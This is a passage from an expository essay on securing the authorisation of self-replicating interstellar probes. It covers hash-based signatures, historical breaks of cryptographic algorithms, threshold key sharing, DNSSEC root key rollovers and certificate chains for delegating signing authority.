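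3. To sign a licence, it hashes the licence to get 256 bits. For each bit it reveals one number from the matching pair: the first if the bit is 0, the second if it is 1.
4. The verifier hashes the licence, hashes the 256 revealed numbers and compares each result with the matching entry in the public key.

A forger who alters the licence changes about half the bits of its hash. For each changed bit, the forger needs a number that the origin has kept secret, and can get it only by inverting the hash function. Lamport's method therefore builds a signature almost directly from a one-way function. The public key is 16,384 bytes and the signature is 8,192 bytes.

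The key is safe for only one signature, because each signature reveals half of it. Suppose the hash had just four bits and the origin signed two licences with the same key:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First licence, hash 0110 | First number | Second number | Second number | First number |
| Second licence, hash 1010 | Second number | First number | Second number | First number |
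| The forger now has | Both | Both | Second only | First only |

The forger can now sign any licence whose hash ends in 10, including 0010 and 1110, which the origin never signed. The forger only has to adjust the wording of a false licence until its hash ends in 10. This is easy if the licence covers an altered blueprint, because the forger can add meaningless data to the blueprint and keep trying.

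With a 256-bit hash, two signatures typically agree in about 128 positions, so the forger would have to try about 2¹²⁸ licences. Each further signature roughly halves the number of positions where they all agree. After three signatures the forger needs about 2⁶⁴ tries, after four about 4 billion, and after five about 65,000.

Modern versions save space with a method that Robert Winternitz suggested. The signer starts with a secret number, hashes it 255 times in a row, and publishes the last value. The signer can then sign eight bits by revealing a value partway along this chain. The verifier hashes that value the remaining number of times and checks that the result matches the public value. Since anyone can move forward along a chain, the signer also signs a checksum that falls whenever a message value rises. A forger who moved forward on one chain would therefore have to move backward on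 another. With 32 chains for the message and two for the checksum, the revealed values take up 1,088 bytes instead of 8,192.

### Merkle's tree

A probe could not store a separate public key for every licence it might receive. Ralph Merkle solved this in the late 1970s by combining many one-time keys into a single public key.

For example, an origin with eight one-time keys hashes each public key to get eight values, called leaves. It hashes the leaves in pairs to get four values, then hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes those two together to get one. The verifier has to store only this last value, the root of the tree.

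When the origin signs with the third key, it sends the one-time signature, the third public key and three other hashes: leaf 4, the value above leaves 1 and 2, and the value above leaves 5 to 8. The verifier checks the one-time signature and hashes the public key to get leaf 3. It then combines leaf 3 with leaf 4, the result with the value for leaves 1 and 2, and that result with the value for leaves 5 to 8. If the final value matches the stored root, the third key belongs to the origin. To substitute a different key, a forger would have to find hashes that led to the same root.

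Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of signatures available and adds one 32-byte hash to each signature. A tree with 20 levels allows about a million licences, and one with 39 levels allows about 550 billion, enough to license each of the 424 billion probes in Ellery's calculation.

The origin has to fix this limit before launch, but the limit alone would not stop a thief who stole the secret keys from licensing more copies. The thief could use the same leaf to sign many different licences and send them to different probes. The limit would restrict a thief only if each verifier accepted just a few leaves reserved for its own probe, and accepted each of them once.

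The standard versions of Merkle's scheme are LMS and XMSS. Their main weakness is that the signer has to record which one-time keys it has used. If the origin restored its signing computer from an old backup, it might reuse a key without noticing. A third standard, SLH-DSA, needs no record. It uses several layers of trees and picks from so many keys that heavy reuse is extremely unlikely within its limit of 2⁶⁴ signatures. The keys at the bottom can also be used safely a few times. The drawback of SLH-DSA is that its signatures are much larger.

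| Scheme | Signature size | Time to send at 1,000 bits per second | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (Ed25519) | 64 bytes | 0.5 seconds | A large quantum computer can forge it |
| RSA, 3,072-bit | 384 bytes | 3 seconds | A large quantum computer can forge it |
| ML-DSA, highest level | 4,627 bytes | 37 seconds | Attacks on structured lattices may improve |
| LMS, 20 levels | 1,772 bytes | 14 seconds | Reusing a key permits forgery |
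| XMSS, 20 levels | 2,820 bytes | 23 seconds | Reusing a key permits forgery |
| SLH-DSA, highest level, small version | 29,792 bytes | 4 minutes | Large signatures |

Four minutes of transmission is trivial beside a 12-year journey, so the usual objection to SLH-DSA, that its signatures are large, hardly applies. An origin that signs rarely and keeps careful records could use LMS, but the records would have to last as long as the keys. SLH-DSA is safer for an institution that might lose its records at some point in a thousand years.

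### How algorithms have failed

Ronald Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions, which are pairs of different messages with the same MD5 hash. A forger with a collision can persuade someone to sign a harmless message and then attach the signature to a harmful one.

Attackers forged a Microsoft certificate to spread Flame, a piece of espionage malware. One of Microsoft's licensing services still used MD5 to sign certificates for customers. The attackers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one that the service would sign and one that could be used to sign software. They moved the signature from the first to the second, and Flame then spread through local networks disguised as a Windows update. Researchers discovered Flame in 2012, eight years after the weakness in MD5 became public.

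MD5's successor SHA-1 dates from 1995. Wang's team described a theoretical attack in 2005, and researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first collision in 2017, using about 2⁶³ hash calculations. Users had 12 years' warning, though many were slow to act on it.

Collisions alone would not let an outsider alter a licence that the origin had already signed, because the outsider would need a second message with the same hash as that licence. Nobody has published a practical way to find one, even for MD5. The blueprint hash is more exposed, because an engineer at the origin could prepare a safe blueprint and a dangerous one with the same hash, submit the safe one for approval, and load the other into the probe.

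Rainbow, a 2005 signature scheme built on systems of quadratic equations, failed with much less warning. It had reached the final round of NIST's post-quantum competition. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for its smallest proposed version in a weekend on a laptop, and NIST did not standardize Rainbow.

Attacks can also make forgery easier without breaking a scheme completely. In November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found easier ways to forge signatures and factor keys in 1,024-bit RSA, an old size that some equipment still uses. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. Antipov (2026) reported in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that one forgery took four billion queries and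 that computing costs fell 3.5-fold. A machine that signed automatically might answer that many queries, but an origin that signed only a few thousand licences and wrote the wording itself never would.

MD5 lasted 12 years before its first public collision, SHA-1 lasted 22, and Rainbow lasted 17 before Beullens's attack. These algorithms all failed, so they understate how long a good one can survive. Lamport's construction is still sound after 47 years, as long as the designer uses a good hash function. But even 47 years would be only a small part of probe 17's journey.

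### The energy cost of guessing

If nobody ever finds a shortcut, a forger has to guess. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 2.7 K, roughly the temperature of empty space today, that minimum is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Over 10 billion years at that rate, it would release about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules, enough to erase about 2²²¹ bits. A galaxy of a hundred billion such stars would release enough to erase about 2²⁵⁸ bits. If every guess erases at least one bit, trying every possible 256-bit key would use about a quarter of the galaxy's output over those 10 billion years.

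The same calculation does not rule out an attack that needs 2¹²⁸ operations. Erasing 2¹²⁸ bits would take about 9 × 10¹⁵ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in roughly 100 days. Real computers use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, but a civilization might have thousands of years to improve them. Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash takes only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, so a careful designer would use a 512-bit hash for the blueprint, which adds 32 bytes to the licence.

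Reversible computing weakens the argument further. Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing information, by reversing its steps to clear its memory. Such a computer could make each guess with as little energy as its builders liked if it ran slowly enough. The 2²⁵⁸ figure is therefore a limit on ordinary computers, and there is no equally simple physical limit on guessing in general.

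Grover's algorithm, which Lov Grover published in 1996, lets a quantum computer search N possibilities in only about √N steps, so finding a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. These steps are reversible too, but they must run one after another, and at a billion steps per second they would take nearly 10²² years. A million quantum computers would finish only a thousand times sooner than one, so finishing within 10 billion years would take nearly 10²⁴ of them. A 512-bit key raises the number of steps back to about 2²⁵⁶.

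An origin can thus make guessing every possibility hopeless by adding a few more bytes. But the breaks in MD5, SHA-1, Rainbow and HAWK all came from mathematical shortcuts, and no energy calculation rules those out.

### A break while the probes are in flight

If probe 17 relies on ML-DSA alone and someone learns to forge ML-DSA signatures in year 1000, two centuries before the probe arrives, it will accept any licence the forger sends. The forger needs only a transmitter and the public key, which is in every probe. Licences that other probes have already used are unaffected.

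Ryan says that on Earth, replacing encryption has been more urgent than replacing signatures. Eavesdroppers can record encrypted messages today and read them once they have a quantum computer, while a forged signature is useful only if someone still accepts the old algorithm. For probes, replacing signatures is more urgent, because the verifier may keep accepting the old algorithm for thousands of years.

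If the signature algorithm is broken, the origin can still order a probe to stop. A forger can too, but a false stop order only delays the expedition. If an ML-DSA signature is the only proof that an order to trust a new key is genuine, a forger can send such an order with their own key and take over the probe. The makers therefore have to provide a second way to verify these orders before launch.

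Each licence can carry two signatures, for example ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, with the verifier requiring both. CIRG recommends such hybrids if the schemes have different mathematical foundations. A forger would have to break both schemes, and the protection works from launch without depending on a warning from home. If each scheme had a one-in-ten chance of failing during the mission, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be one in a hundred.

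Two signature schemes are hard to make fully independent. ML-DSA uses the SHA-3 family of hash functions, so the designers should pair it with the version of SLH-DSA that uses the older SHA-2 family. They should also hash the blueprint with both families. Otherwise, a weakness in one hash function could let an altered blueprint pass both signature checks, even if the signature schemes themselves were sound. A general advance in mathematics could also defeat several schemes at about the same time. Within a five-month period in 2026, AI systems produced the attack on HAWK, the savings against 1,024-bit RSA and the quantum algorithm for structured lattices. Requiring two signatures also means that losing either secret key stops replication.

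Another remedy is a dormant key, which the origin never uses in normal operation. A forger would therefore have no earlier signatures to study. Each probe would carry the root of the key's hash tree. If the old algorithm were broken, the origin would use the dormant key to sign an order to stop accepting that algorithm and require hash-based signatures from then on. The root takes up 32 bytes, and a tree with ten levels would allow 1,024 such orders. Checking an order takes little more than repeated hashing, so the makers could build the whole procedure into permanent hardware.

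But the dormant key gives no protection until the probe receives the order to switch to it. A probe near Tau Ceti would receive that order 12 years after the origin discovers the break. A forger who found the break first and kept it secret, or who jammed the order, would have longer. The private key would also have to survive unused for centuries. Two signatures are the better defence against a sudden break, and a dormant key is more useful for recovering afterwards.

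Neither remedy lets a probe use an algorithm invented after launch. That requires a verifier that the origin can update. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US National Security Agency stressed replaceability as much as strength in its advice, and told organizations to deal with equipment that they cannot patch. CIRG likewise recommends systems whose owners can replace the algorithms quickly.

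For a probe, this is also the most dangerous remedy. A forged licence for two copies permits only those two, but a forged update could install a verifier that approves everything, and every descendant might inherit it. Flame shows how valuable an update channel is to an attacker. The origin could require extra signatures on updates and make the probe wait decades before installing one, so that a cancellation has time to arrive. An attacker who stole all the necessary keys could still replace the verifier if no cancellation got through.

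A safer design would let updates add checks but never remove them. The permanent hardware would always require the two original signatures. Any new algorithm would run in an isolated part of the verifier that could only accept or reject a licence, and construction would require every check to accept. A malicious update could then block replication but could not authorise it. Old algorithms would stay in place after they were broken, which does no harm as long as a later check is sound. Even if the origin lost the secret key for a thoroughly broken algorithm, it could still issue licences by forging that signature.

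The stored blueprint would need the same update, or the two probes bound for Beta Hydri would leave without the new check. Later licences would have to carry the updated blueprint's hash.

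## Keeping the root keys safe for thousands of years

No signature algorithm gives protection once someone steals the secret key. The most important key is the root key, the origin's top signing key, from which all other authority in the scheme derives. A thief could use it to license as many copies as they liked. If the origin lost it, probes could still use the licences they already held, but they would never receive another.

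Precautions against theft of the key tend to make its loss more likely, and precautions against loss tend to make theft easier. Keeping copies in ten cities would protect the key from fire, but would give a thief ten places to try. A machine that erases the key when opened would stop most thieves, but a faulty sensor could also erase it.

In *Computer Systems Established, Maintained and Trusted by Mutually Suspicious Groups*, Chaum (1982) designed "vaults", sealed computers that erase their contents if anyone tries to open them. Each vault saved encrypted backups outside itself in case of accidental erasure, and a group of trustees held parts of the key to them. But enough trustees acting together could read the backups in secret. Chaum therefore had a network of vaults keep some of the key parts, so that the trustees had to request them and the network could record each request.

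### Splitting a key among several holders

In 1970 the IBM cryptographer Horst Feistel described a way to split a key into random parts that add up to it. Recovering the key takes every part, so if one is lost, the key is too. In 1979 Chaum, George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found ways to split a key so that some of the parts are enough to recover it. In these threshold schemes, any k of the n holders can recover the key together, but fewer than k cannot.

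Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. To split the toy RSA key's secret exponent, 7, among three holders so that any two can recover it, a dealer picks a random slope, say 5. The dealer then calculates 7 + 5x for each holder's number x and keeps the remainder after dividing by 13. Holder 1 gets 12, holder 2 gets 4 (from 17) and holder 3 gets 9 (from 22).

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Holders 1 and 2 can find it by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 12 − 4 = 20, then taking the remainder after division by 13, which is 7. Holder 1 alone learns nothing, because every possible secret from 0 to 12 fits the share 12 with some slope. This is true however fast the holder's computer is, so secret sharing, unlike a signature, needs no unproved assumption. For a five-of-nine scheme, the dealer uses a curve that takes five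 points to determine.

Raising the threshold makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. The table assumes that each holder has a 10% chance per decade of losing their share and a 10% chance per decade of a thief copying it, with all these events independent.

| Holders needed | Chance of losing the key in a decade | Chance that a thief gets the key in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | One in a billion | 61% |
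| 3 of 9 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.089% | 0.089% |
| 7 of 9 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 9 of 9 | 61% | One in a billion |

A five-of-nine threshold protects equally against loss and theft, since five shares must be lost to destroy the key and five must be stolen to reconstruct it. An origin that feared runaway replication more than an early end to the expedition would choose a higher threshold.

If every keyholder must take part, one lost key can block the whole process, as the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, found in 2025. Its election for seven posts used a voting system in which three trustees each held a key, according to heise online's *WTF*. The association's announcement, reposted in *When your security is too secure*, explained that all three had to take part in decrypting the result so that no two could collude.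 One trustee lost his key, and nobody could count the votes. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identified him as Moti Yung.

The IACR voided the election and reran it with a new trustee, clearer written procedures and a rule that any two of the three keys would be enough, according to the news site DIGIT. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, the new rule cuts the chance of another failure from about 3% to 0.03%. But two dishonest trustees can now decrypt the votes without the third.

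### Signing without assembling the key

If the holders combine their shares on one computer to sign a licence, whoever controls that computer can copy the whole key. Threshold signing avoids this by having each holder compute part of the signature separately.

The toy RSA key, whose secret exponent is 7, can be split between two holders because exponents that differ by 20 give the same result. One holder gets 12 and the other gets 15, which add up to 27, or 7 after subtracting 20. To sign the licence with hash 24, the first holder computes 24¹², which leaves 15 on division by 33, and the second computes 24¹⁵, which leaves 21. Multiplying these remainders gives 315, which leaves 18, the same signature the whole key produced. The holders sign without reassembling the secret exponent, and a probe cannot detect that two people signed. This version needs both holders, but in 2000 Victor Shoup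 published a practical RSA scheme in which any k of n holders can sign.

The method works because multiplying powers adds their exponents. Hash functions have no such structure, so it doesn't work for hash-based signatures, which are otherwise among the best choices for a long mission. Lamport's one-time signature can still be split among holders, because signing only means revealing some of its secret numbers. Nine holders could keep Shamir shares of every number and release only the shares that a particular licence requires. A million one-time keys would take up about 16 gigabytes per holder. However, some machine has to generate the numbers and hash them to make the public key, and that machine briefly holds all the secret numbers, unless the holders do the work through a joint calculation, which takes far more computing.

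The holders also have to avoid using a one-time key twice. Two groups of five might each sign a different licence with the same key, unaware of each other. Chaum proved for his vaults that any two groups of m members, chosen from p, have at least 2m − p members in common. Two groups of five out of nine therefore share at least one holder, who could notice the reuse and refuse to sign. If only one holder is shared and that holder is careless, the protection fails. Requiring six of nine raises the minimum overlap to three holders.

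### Renewing the shares

A patient thief could steal one share per century and have five after 500 years. In 1995 Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung published a defence called proactive refresh, in which the holders regularly replace their shares without changing the secret. (Yung was the trustee who lost his key 30 years later, so expertise is evidently not enough to prevent loss.)

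In Shamir's scheme, the holders add a second line that equals zero at x = 0. Each holder contributes a random line of this kind, so nobody controls the total. If the total is 3x, the example changes like this:

| Holder | Old share | Amount added | New share, after division by 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Holders 1 and 2 now compute 2 × 2 − 10 = −6. Adding 13 gives 7, the same secret as before. A thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 2's new one gets 2 × 12 − 10 = 14, and subtracting 13 gives 1, the wrong answer. The old shares are useless as long as the holders have erased enough of them. The holders can also make a new share for someone who has lost theirs. The public key never changes, so the holders don't need to notify the probes.

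Chaum had the related idea of regularly changing the keys that encrypted his network's backups, so that nobody could ever decrypt obsolete backups. Proactive refresh instead protects a secret that has to stay in use.

Renewing the shares more often greatly reduces the chance of losing the key. With nine holders, a threshold of five, a 10% chance of losing each share per decade and renewal every decade, the chance of losing the key is 0.089% per decade, or about 59% over 10,000 years. If each share instead has a 1% chance of loss per year and the holders renew every year, the chance over 10,000 years is only about 0.01%. The risk falls mainly because the holders replace lost shares before others go missing, since a 1% chance of loss per year is almost 10% per decade.

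But yearly renewal over 10,000 years also gives the holders 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If each renewal had a one-in-100,000 chance of giving everyone faulty shares, the holders would have about a 10% chance of destroying the key themselves. They should therefore test the new shares by signing a harmless message before they erase the old ones.

### When the holders fail together

The weakest assumption behind these figures is that holders lose their shares independently. One decade in fifty might instead bring a war in which each holder has an even chance of losing their share, with the other decades slightly safer so that the average loss stays at 10%. The chance of losing five or more shares in a war decade would then be one half. This would raise the overall chance of losing the key from 0.089% to about 1.06% per decade, and the key would last about 940 years on average.

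Yearly renewal would do little to protect the key if most of the shares were lost in the same few weeks. If a disaster destroyed most of the shares once every 10,000 years on average, such disasters alone would give a 63% chance of losing the key in that time, compared with 0.01% from independent losses.

Keeping the holders far apart helps protect their shares. Chaum suggested putting vaults in satellites or at the bottom of deep wells, and an origin with interstellar probes could presumably spread its holders over several planets. Messages between them would take hours, but that hardly matters for a licence that will travel for 12 years. The holders should also run different software, because a single flaw could otherwise expose or erase every share. As a last resort, Chaum's design let a much larger group restore the system after a disaster. For a bank, this might be a two-thirds majority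 of its customers. An origin could give the same power to thousands of citizens, though a second set of shares would give thieves a second target.

Few institutions have lasted 1,000 years, let alone 10,000. The educator Clark Kerr counted about 85 institutions in the Western world that existed by 1520 and still survived in recognizable form, 70 of them universities. The Japanese temple builder Kongō Gumi, traditionally dated to 578, stayed independent until 2006. If institutions last 500 years on average and are equally likely to fail at any age, a given one has about a two-in-a-billion chance of lasting 10,000 years.

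A threshold scheme doesn't need any one institution to last that long, but the holders must keep appointing replacements. If holders last 500 years on average, each has about a 2% chance of failing in a given decade. If the others always replace a failed holder by the end of the decade, the chance of losing the key over 10,000 years is about 0.04%, again assuming failures are independent.

Institutions can also survive but split. Between 1378 and 1417, two and later three men claimed to be pope at the same time. If signing requires more than half of the key holders, at most one rival faction can sign, and possibly none can.

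The history of records is only partly encouraging. Clay tablets from Mesopotamia have lasted about 5,000 years, but for most of the last 2,000 nobody could read them. The Domesday Book, an English survey from 1086, is still legible, while the laser discs of the BBC's 1986 Domesday Project were hard to read by about 2002 because the players were disappearing. Many old texts survived because people made many copies, but copying a secret makes it more likely to leak. The Byzantine Empire guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so closely that historians still don't know exactly what it was. Renewing the key shares regularly makes the storage medium less important, since each share only has to last until the next renewal.

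### The internet's root key

The best-documented example of guarding a root key in public is in the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC signs the answers so that computers can detect forgeries. Its signatures depend on a single root key, which the nonprofit ICANN manages through a set of functions called IANA.

IANA normally uses the key four times a year, in filmed ceremonies at secure sites in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, and at least three must attend to provide access to the smart cards that activate the signing machine. Another seven people hold shares for recovering the backups, and any five are enough. The machine contains the whole key, so this is not threshold signing. Even so, IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without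 exceptions.

ICANN's DNS root key has been in use only since 2010, and its guardians have already faced problems that affected all of them at once. In February 2020 a safe would not open, and ICANN had to postpone a key ceremony until a locksmith drilled through the lock. Weeks later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so ICANN held ceremonies with remote attendance. It later had to create a new root key because it was upgrading the signing machines. Obsolete hardware could be a much greater problem over 10,000 years.

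### Handing over to a new root key

Proactive refresh keeps the same root key, so it can't help when the origin needs a new algorithm or a different kind of key. In that case, the origin uses the old root key to sign a message that names the new one. A probe that trusts the old key can check this message and then trust the new key.

The internet has replaced the root key for its domain name system twice. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* shows that the first key was in use from 2010 to 2018 and the second from 2018 to 2026. IANA published the third in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. Resolvers, the servers that look up names, could adopt the new key automatically after seeing it for 30 days. This wait gives the rightful owner time to notice a false key. IANA plans to revoke the second key in January 2027. It now aims to change keys every three years and to keep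 each new key on standby for about two years beforehand, so that it can be used early in an emergency.

Both changes went fairly smoothly. The 2018 change, which had been postponed for a year, affected only a handful of resolvers, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018), though two internet providers reported outages. Four days after the 2026 change, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* described an administrator whose older Ubuntu servers stopped resolving signed names, leaving emails undelivered.

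One of the failures resembles what could happen to a probe. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, found that his year-old router still trusted only the second root key, although it had the latest standard software and the new key had been public for 21 months. The router therefore rejected genuine answers as forgeries, so some websites and images would not load. A new software release can fix the router, but nobody can visit a probe to repair it.

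A probe therefore needs a way to catch up on the key changes it has missed. If Earth changes its root key every 200 years and probe 17 travels with its receiver off, the probe will have missed six handovers by the time Earth signs its licence in year 1272. Earth can send the six handover messages along with the licence. The probe uses key 1 to check the message naming key 2, then key 2 to check the message naming key 3, and so on until it reaches key 7, which it uses to check the licence. With the small version of SLH-DSA at its highest security level, the six messages and the licence take about 28 minutes to send at 1,000 bits per second. If Earth changed keys every eight years instead, sending the 159 handover messages would take about ten and a half hours.

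If one handover message in the chain is missing, the probe cannot trace the chain to the current root key and must refuse the licence. This is easy to prevent because the messages are not secret, so anyone can store them, and every colony should do so. New probes should also leave with the latest root key, so that they don't start their journeys needing earlier handover messages to catch up.

A greater danger comes from a probe that has missed every handover, because it still trusts key 1. Someone who stole key 1 in year 1100, long after its retirement, could sign a false handover and take control of the probe before Earth's genuine messages arrived. The holders should therefore destroy each root key once they have signed the handover and tested the new key. In a five-of-nine scheme, only five holders need to destroy their shares, because the remaining four shares cannot sign anything. However,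 nobody can prove that a holder has not kept a hidden copy, and a destroyed key cannot be used to start again if its successor is lost.

### Signing in advance and destroying the key

An origin could avoid guarding a signing key for thousands of years by signing all the licences it will ever need and then destroying the key. The internet's root key managers did something similar on a small scale in April 2020. Because the pandemic made the next signing ceremony uncertain, they produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

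Storing the licences would be easy. Barlow's plan to send mostly probes that cannot reproduce implies about 100 million full replications for a galaxy of 100 billion stars. A licence with a large hash-based signature is about 30 kilobytes, so licences for all the replications would fit in about 3 terabytes.

The main advantage is that a later thief could steal only licences that the origin had already written. Someone who stole the entire stock could release licences that the origin had meant to withhold, but could not create more. The same limit would apply to a future government that seized the origin's archives. This does not protect against a broken signature algorithm, because a forger who could exploit the break wouldn't need the original key.

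Signing the licences in advance forces the origin to decide almost everything before it knows much about the destinations. It could still withhold a licence if a probe found life, but it couldn't approve an improved blueprint, choose a different star or replace a licence that named a lost probe. Signing several versions of each licence would give it more choice, but would also give a thief more licences to release. Losing every copy of the signed licences would end replication as surely as losing the key.

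Advance signing suits the first wave of Barlow's expedition best. Those probes go to at most 100 nearby stars, which astronomers can study before launch, and their reports come back within decades of their arrival. Later colonies are harder to plan for because their parents may not exist for thousands of years. For those colonies, it is worth guarding a working root key and keeping a small stock of pre-signed replacement licences in case the holders lose the key.

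## Delegating signing authority to distant probes

A probe 10,000 light-years from home would wait 20,000 years for the origin to answer a request. The origin could avoid this delay by giving distant colonies their own signing keys, so that they can issue licences. But every colony with a signing key gives a thief another target, so the origin should delegate only where it has to.

### How long a probe would wait

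A probe D light-years from the origin waits 2D years for a licence, because the request and the reply each take D years. In Barlow's expedition, a probe spends 10,000 years crossing 100 light-years and then 1,000 years building. Waiting for a licence therefore takes longer than building once D exceeds 500 light-years, and longer than the whole 11,000-year cycle once D exceeds 5,500.

The parent colony can report each launch to Earth by radio, so Earth can issue a licence without waiting for the probe to arrive. Radio signals travel 100 times as fast as these probes. If the target star is D light-years from Earth and the parent is 100 light-years closer, the report takes D − 100 years and the licence takes D years. The total is less than the 10,000-year flight if D is below 5,050. The parent can store the licence and retransmit it until the probe replies.

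Faster probes lose most of this advantage. The table assumes 100-light-year hops, 1,000 years of building and an origin that decides at once.

| Probe speed, as a share of light speed | Flight time | Greatest distance at which a licence sent after launch arrives before the probe | Replication cycles in 20,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 years | 5,050 light-years | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1,000 years | 550 light-years | 10 |
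| 50% | 200 years | 150 light-years | 17 |
| 90% | 111 years | 106 light-years | 18 |

Beyond these distances, the origin could still prevent a wait by signing before the launch, or even before anyone has built the parent. But if the star is D light-years away, the origin's latest information from there will be at least 2D years old when the probe acts on the decision. At 10,000 light-years, that is about two generations of slow probes, or 17 generations of probes travelling at half the speed of light.

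Engineers designing networks for the solar system also send security information early. Burleigh, Horres and colleagues (2018), in *Architecture for Delay-Tolerant Key Administration*, proposed distributing public keys to every spacecraft before it needs them, since space agencies plan their radio contacts in advance. Würbs, Baumgärtner and Wallum (2025), in *DTN Key Management in a Security Context Agnostic Way*, ruled out any exchange that needs a reply before work can begin. A signal to Mars can take 24 minutes each way, and sometimes there is no route back.

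The strongest reason to delegate signing authority is that a local signer can use fresh information. Suppose a probe finds complex life that no telescope had detected. The origin could have made its advance licence conditional on the survey finding no life, but the probe's own software would then decide whether the condition was met. A signer at a nearby colony could examine the survey independently and refuse to sign a licence.

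### How a chain of certificates works

A certificate is a signed message that names the holder of a public key and states what the holder may sign. The origin can use one to delegate authority to a colony that didn't exist when the probes left home. For example, the origin uses its root key to sign a certificate for a regional signer, the regional signer signs one for a local signer, and the local signer signs a licence for two copies.

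The probe receives both certificates and the licence, but needs to trust only the root public key in advance. Its verifier checks the regional certificate with the root key, the local certificate with the regional key, and the licence with the local key. It rejects the licence if any signature is invalid or if the licence exceeds a limit in either certificate.

The verifier applies every limit in the chain, so a lower certificate can narrow the authority granted above it but never widen it. If the regional certificate covers stars within 500 light-years and the local one allows 5,000, the limit is still 500. With the small version of SLH-DSA at its highest security level, the three messages take about 12 minutes to send at 1,000 bits per second.

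Web browsers constantly check certificate chains, but spacecraft mostly rely on secrets shared with their operators. Roșu (2025) reported in *SAT.509* that the space agencies' key-management standards still covered only shared secret keys. The agencies were planning a common root, the Intergovernmental Certification Authority, but had not specified exactly what its certificates should contain. Yasmin, Esteves-Verissimo and Shoker (2026) found in *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* that nobody yet operated a certificate authority in space.

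Yasmin and colleagues propose two designs for satellites around Earth. One issues certificates on the ground and checks them in orbit, while the other does both in orbit. The first would suit many colonies, which could store the origin's certificates and licences and pass them on without holding a signing key. An intruder at such a colony could withhold these documents but could not sign new ones.

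There is some evidence that local authorities help. In *KeySpace*, Smailes, Birnbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a network linking Earth, the Moon and Mars. With a single authority on Earth, checking certificates by the usual query method added far too much delay. Placing subordinate authorities in each part of the network cut that delay by about 96%. Smailes and colleagues still thought that users with high security needs might prefer a central authority and accept the delay. A probe's makers have more reason for caution, because a replication signer can permit new machines, while the subordinate authorities in *KeySpace* only confirm that certificates are still valid.

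### What the limits contain

A certificate for a signer 10,000 light-years away might contain these limits:

| Limit | Example | What someone who steals the key still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The parent and the target star must both lie within 500 light-years of a named star | License copies elsewhere |
| Number of copies | 100,000 | Exceed that total, if the probes can enforce it |
| Depth | One further level of signers | Appoint signers who can appoint others |
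| Expiry | Verifiers reject the key after year 1,150,000 | Use the key after that date |

The internet's certificate standard has close equivalents of limits on region and depth. Cooper (2008) explains in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* that a name constraint restricts a signer to certain names, such as those belonging to one company. A path-length limit sets how many further signing certificates may follow in the chain. If this limit is zero, the holder can certify ordinary users but cannot appoint another signer. Yasmin and colleagues suggest adding a satellite's orbit to its certificate so others can check whether it is where it should be. A probe's verifier can similarly compare the permitted region with the surrounding stars.

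Some of the internet's default certificate rules would be dangerous in a probe. If a certificate has no path-length limit, its holder can delegate to any depth. A name constraint has no effect on a certificate that contains no name of the restricted kind. If a verifier followed these rules, someone could escape a limit by leaving a field blank. The verifier should instead fail closed, treating a missing limit as zero and a missing location as forbidden. Cooper also describes a rule worth keeping, which is that software must reject a certificate if it cannot process a constraint marked as critical.

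A signing key's expiry date must allow for travel time. Würbs and colleagues point out that a key's period of use may differ greatly between senders and receivers when messages arrive late. If a signer uses a key for 1,000 years and serves probes up to 500 light-years away, those probes must accept the key for 1,500 years, or its last licences will expire on the way. Someone who steals the key can exploit the extra 500 years by backdating a licence, because a signature doesn't show when it was made.

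The format should also be simple. Roșu cites an analysis of 11 million internet certificates, which found that 21.5% broke the format's rules and that major software libraries accepted some of the faulty ones. Another survey found nearly 200 kinds of optional field in use. Roșu recommends a small, fixed set of these fields for space missions, and wrote a tool for a simplified format in fewer than 3,000 lines of code.

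### Dividing a budget

Suppose the origin authorises one million copies and divides them equally among ten regional signers. If someone steals one regional key, the loss is meant to be limited to 100,000 copies. Writing "100,000" in the certificate doesn't enforce that limit, because each verifier checks only the licences that reach it. The thief could keep signing two-copy licences for different probes long after the total had passed 100,000, and no single probe would detect the excess.

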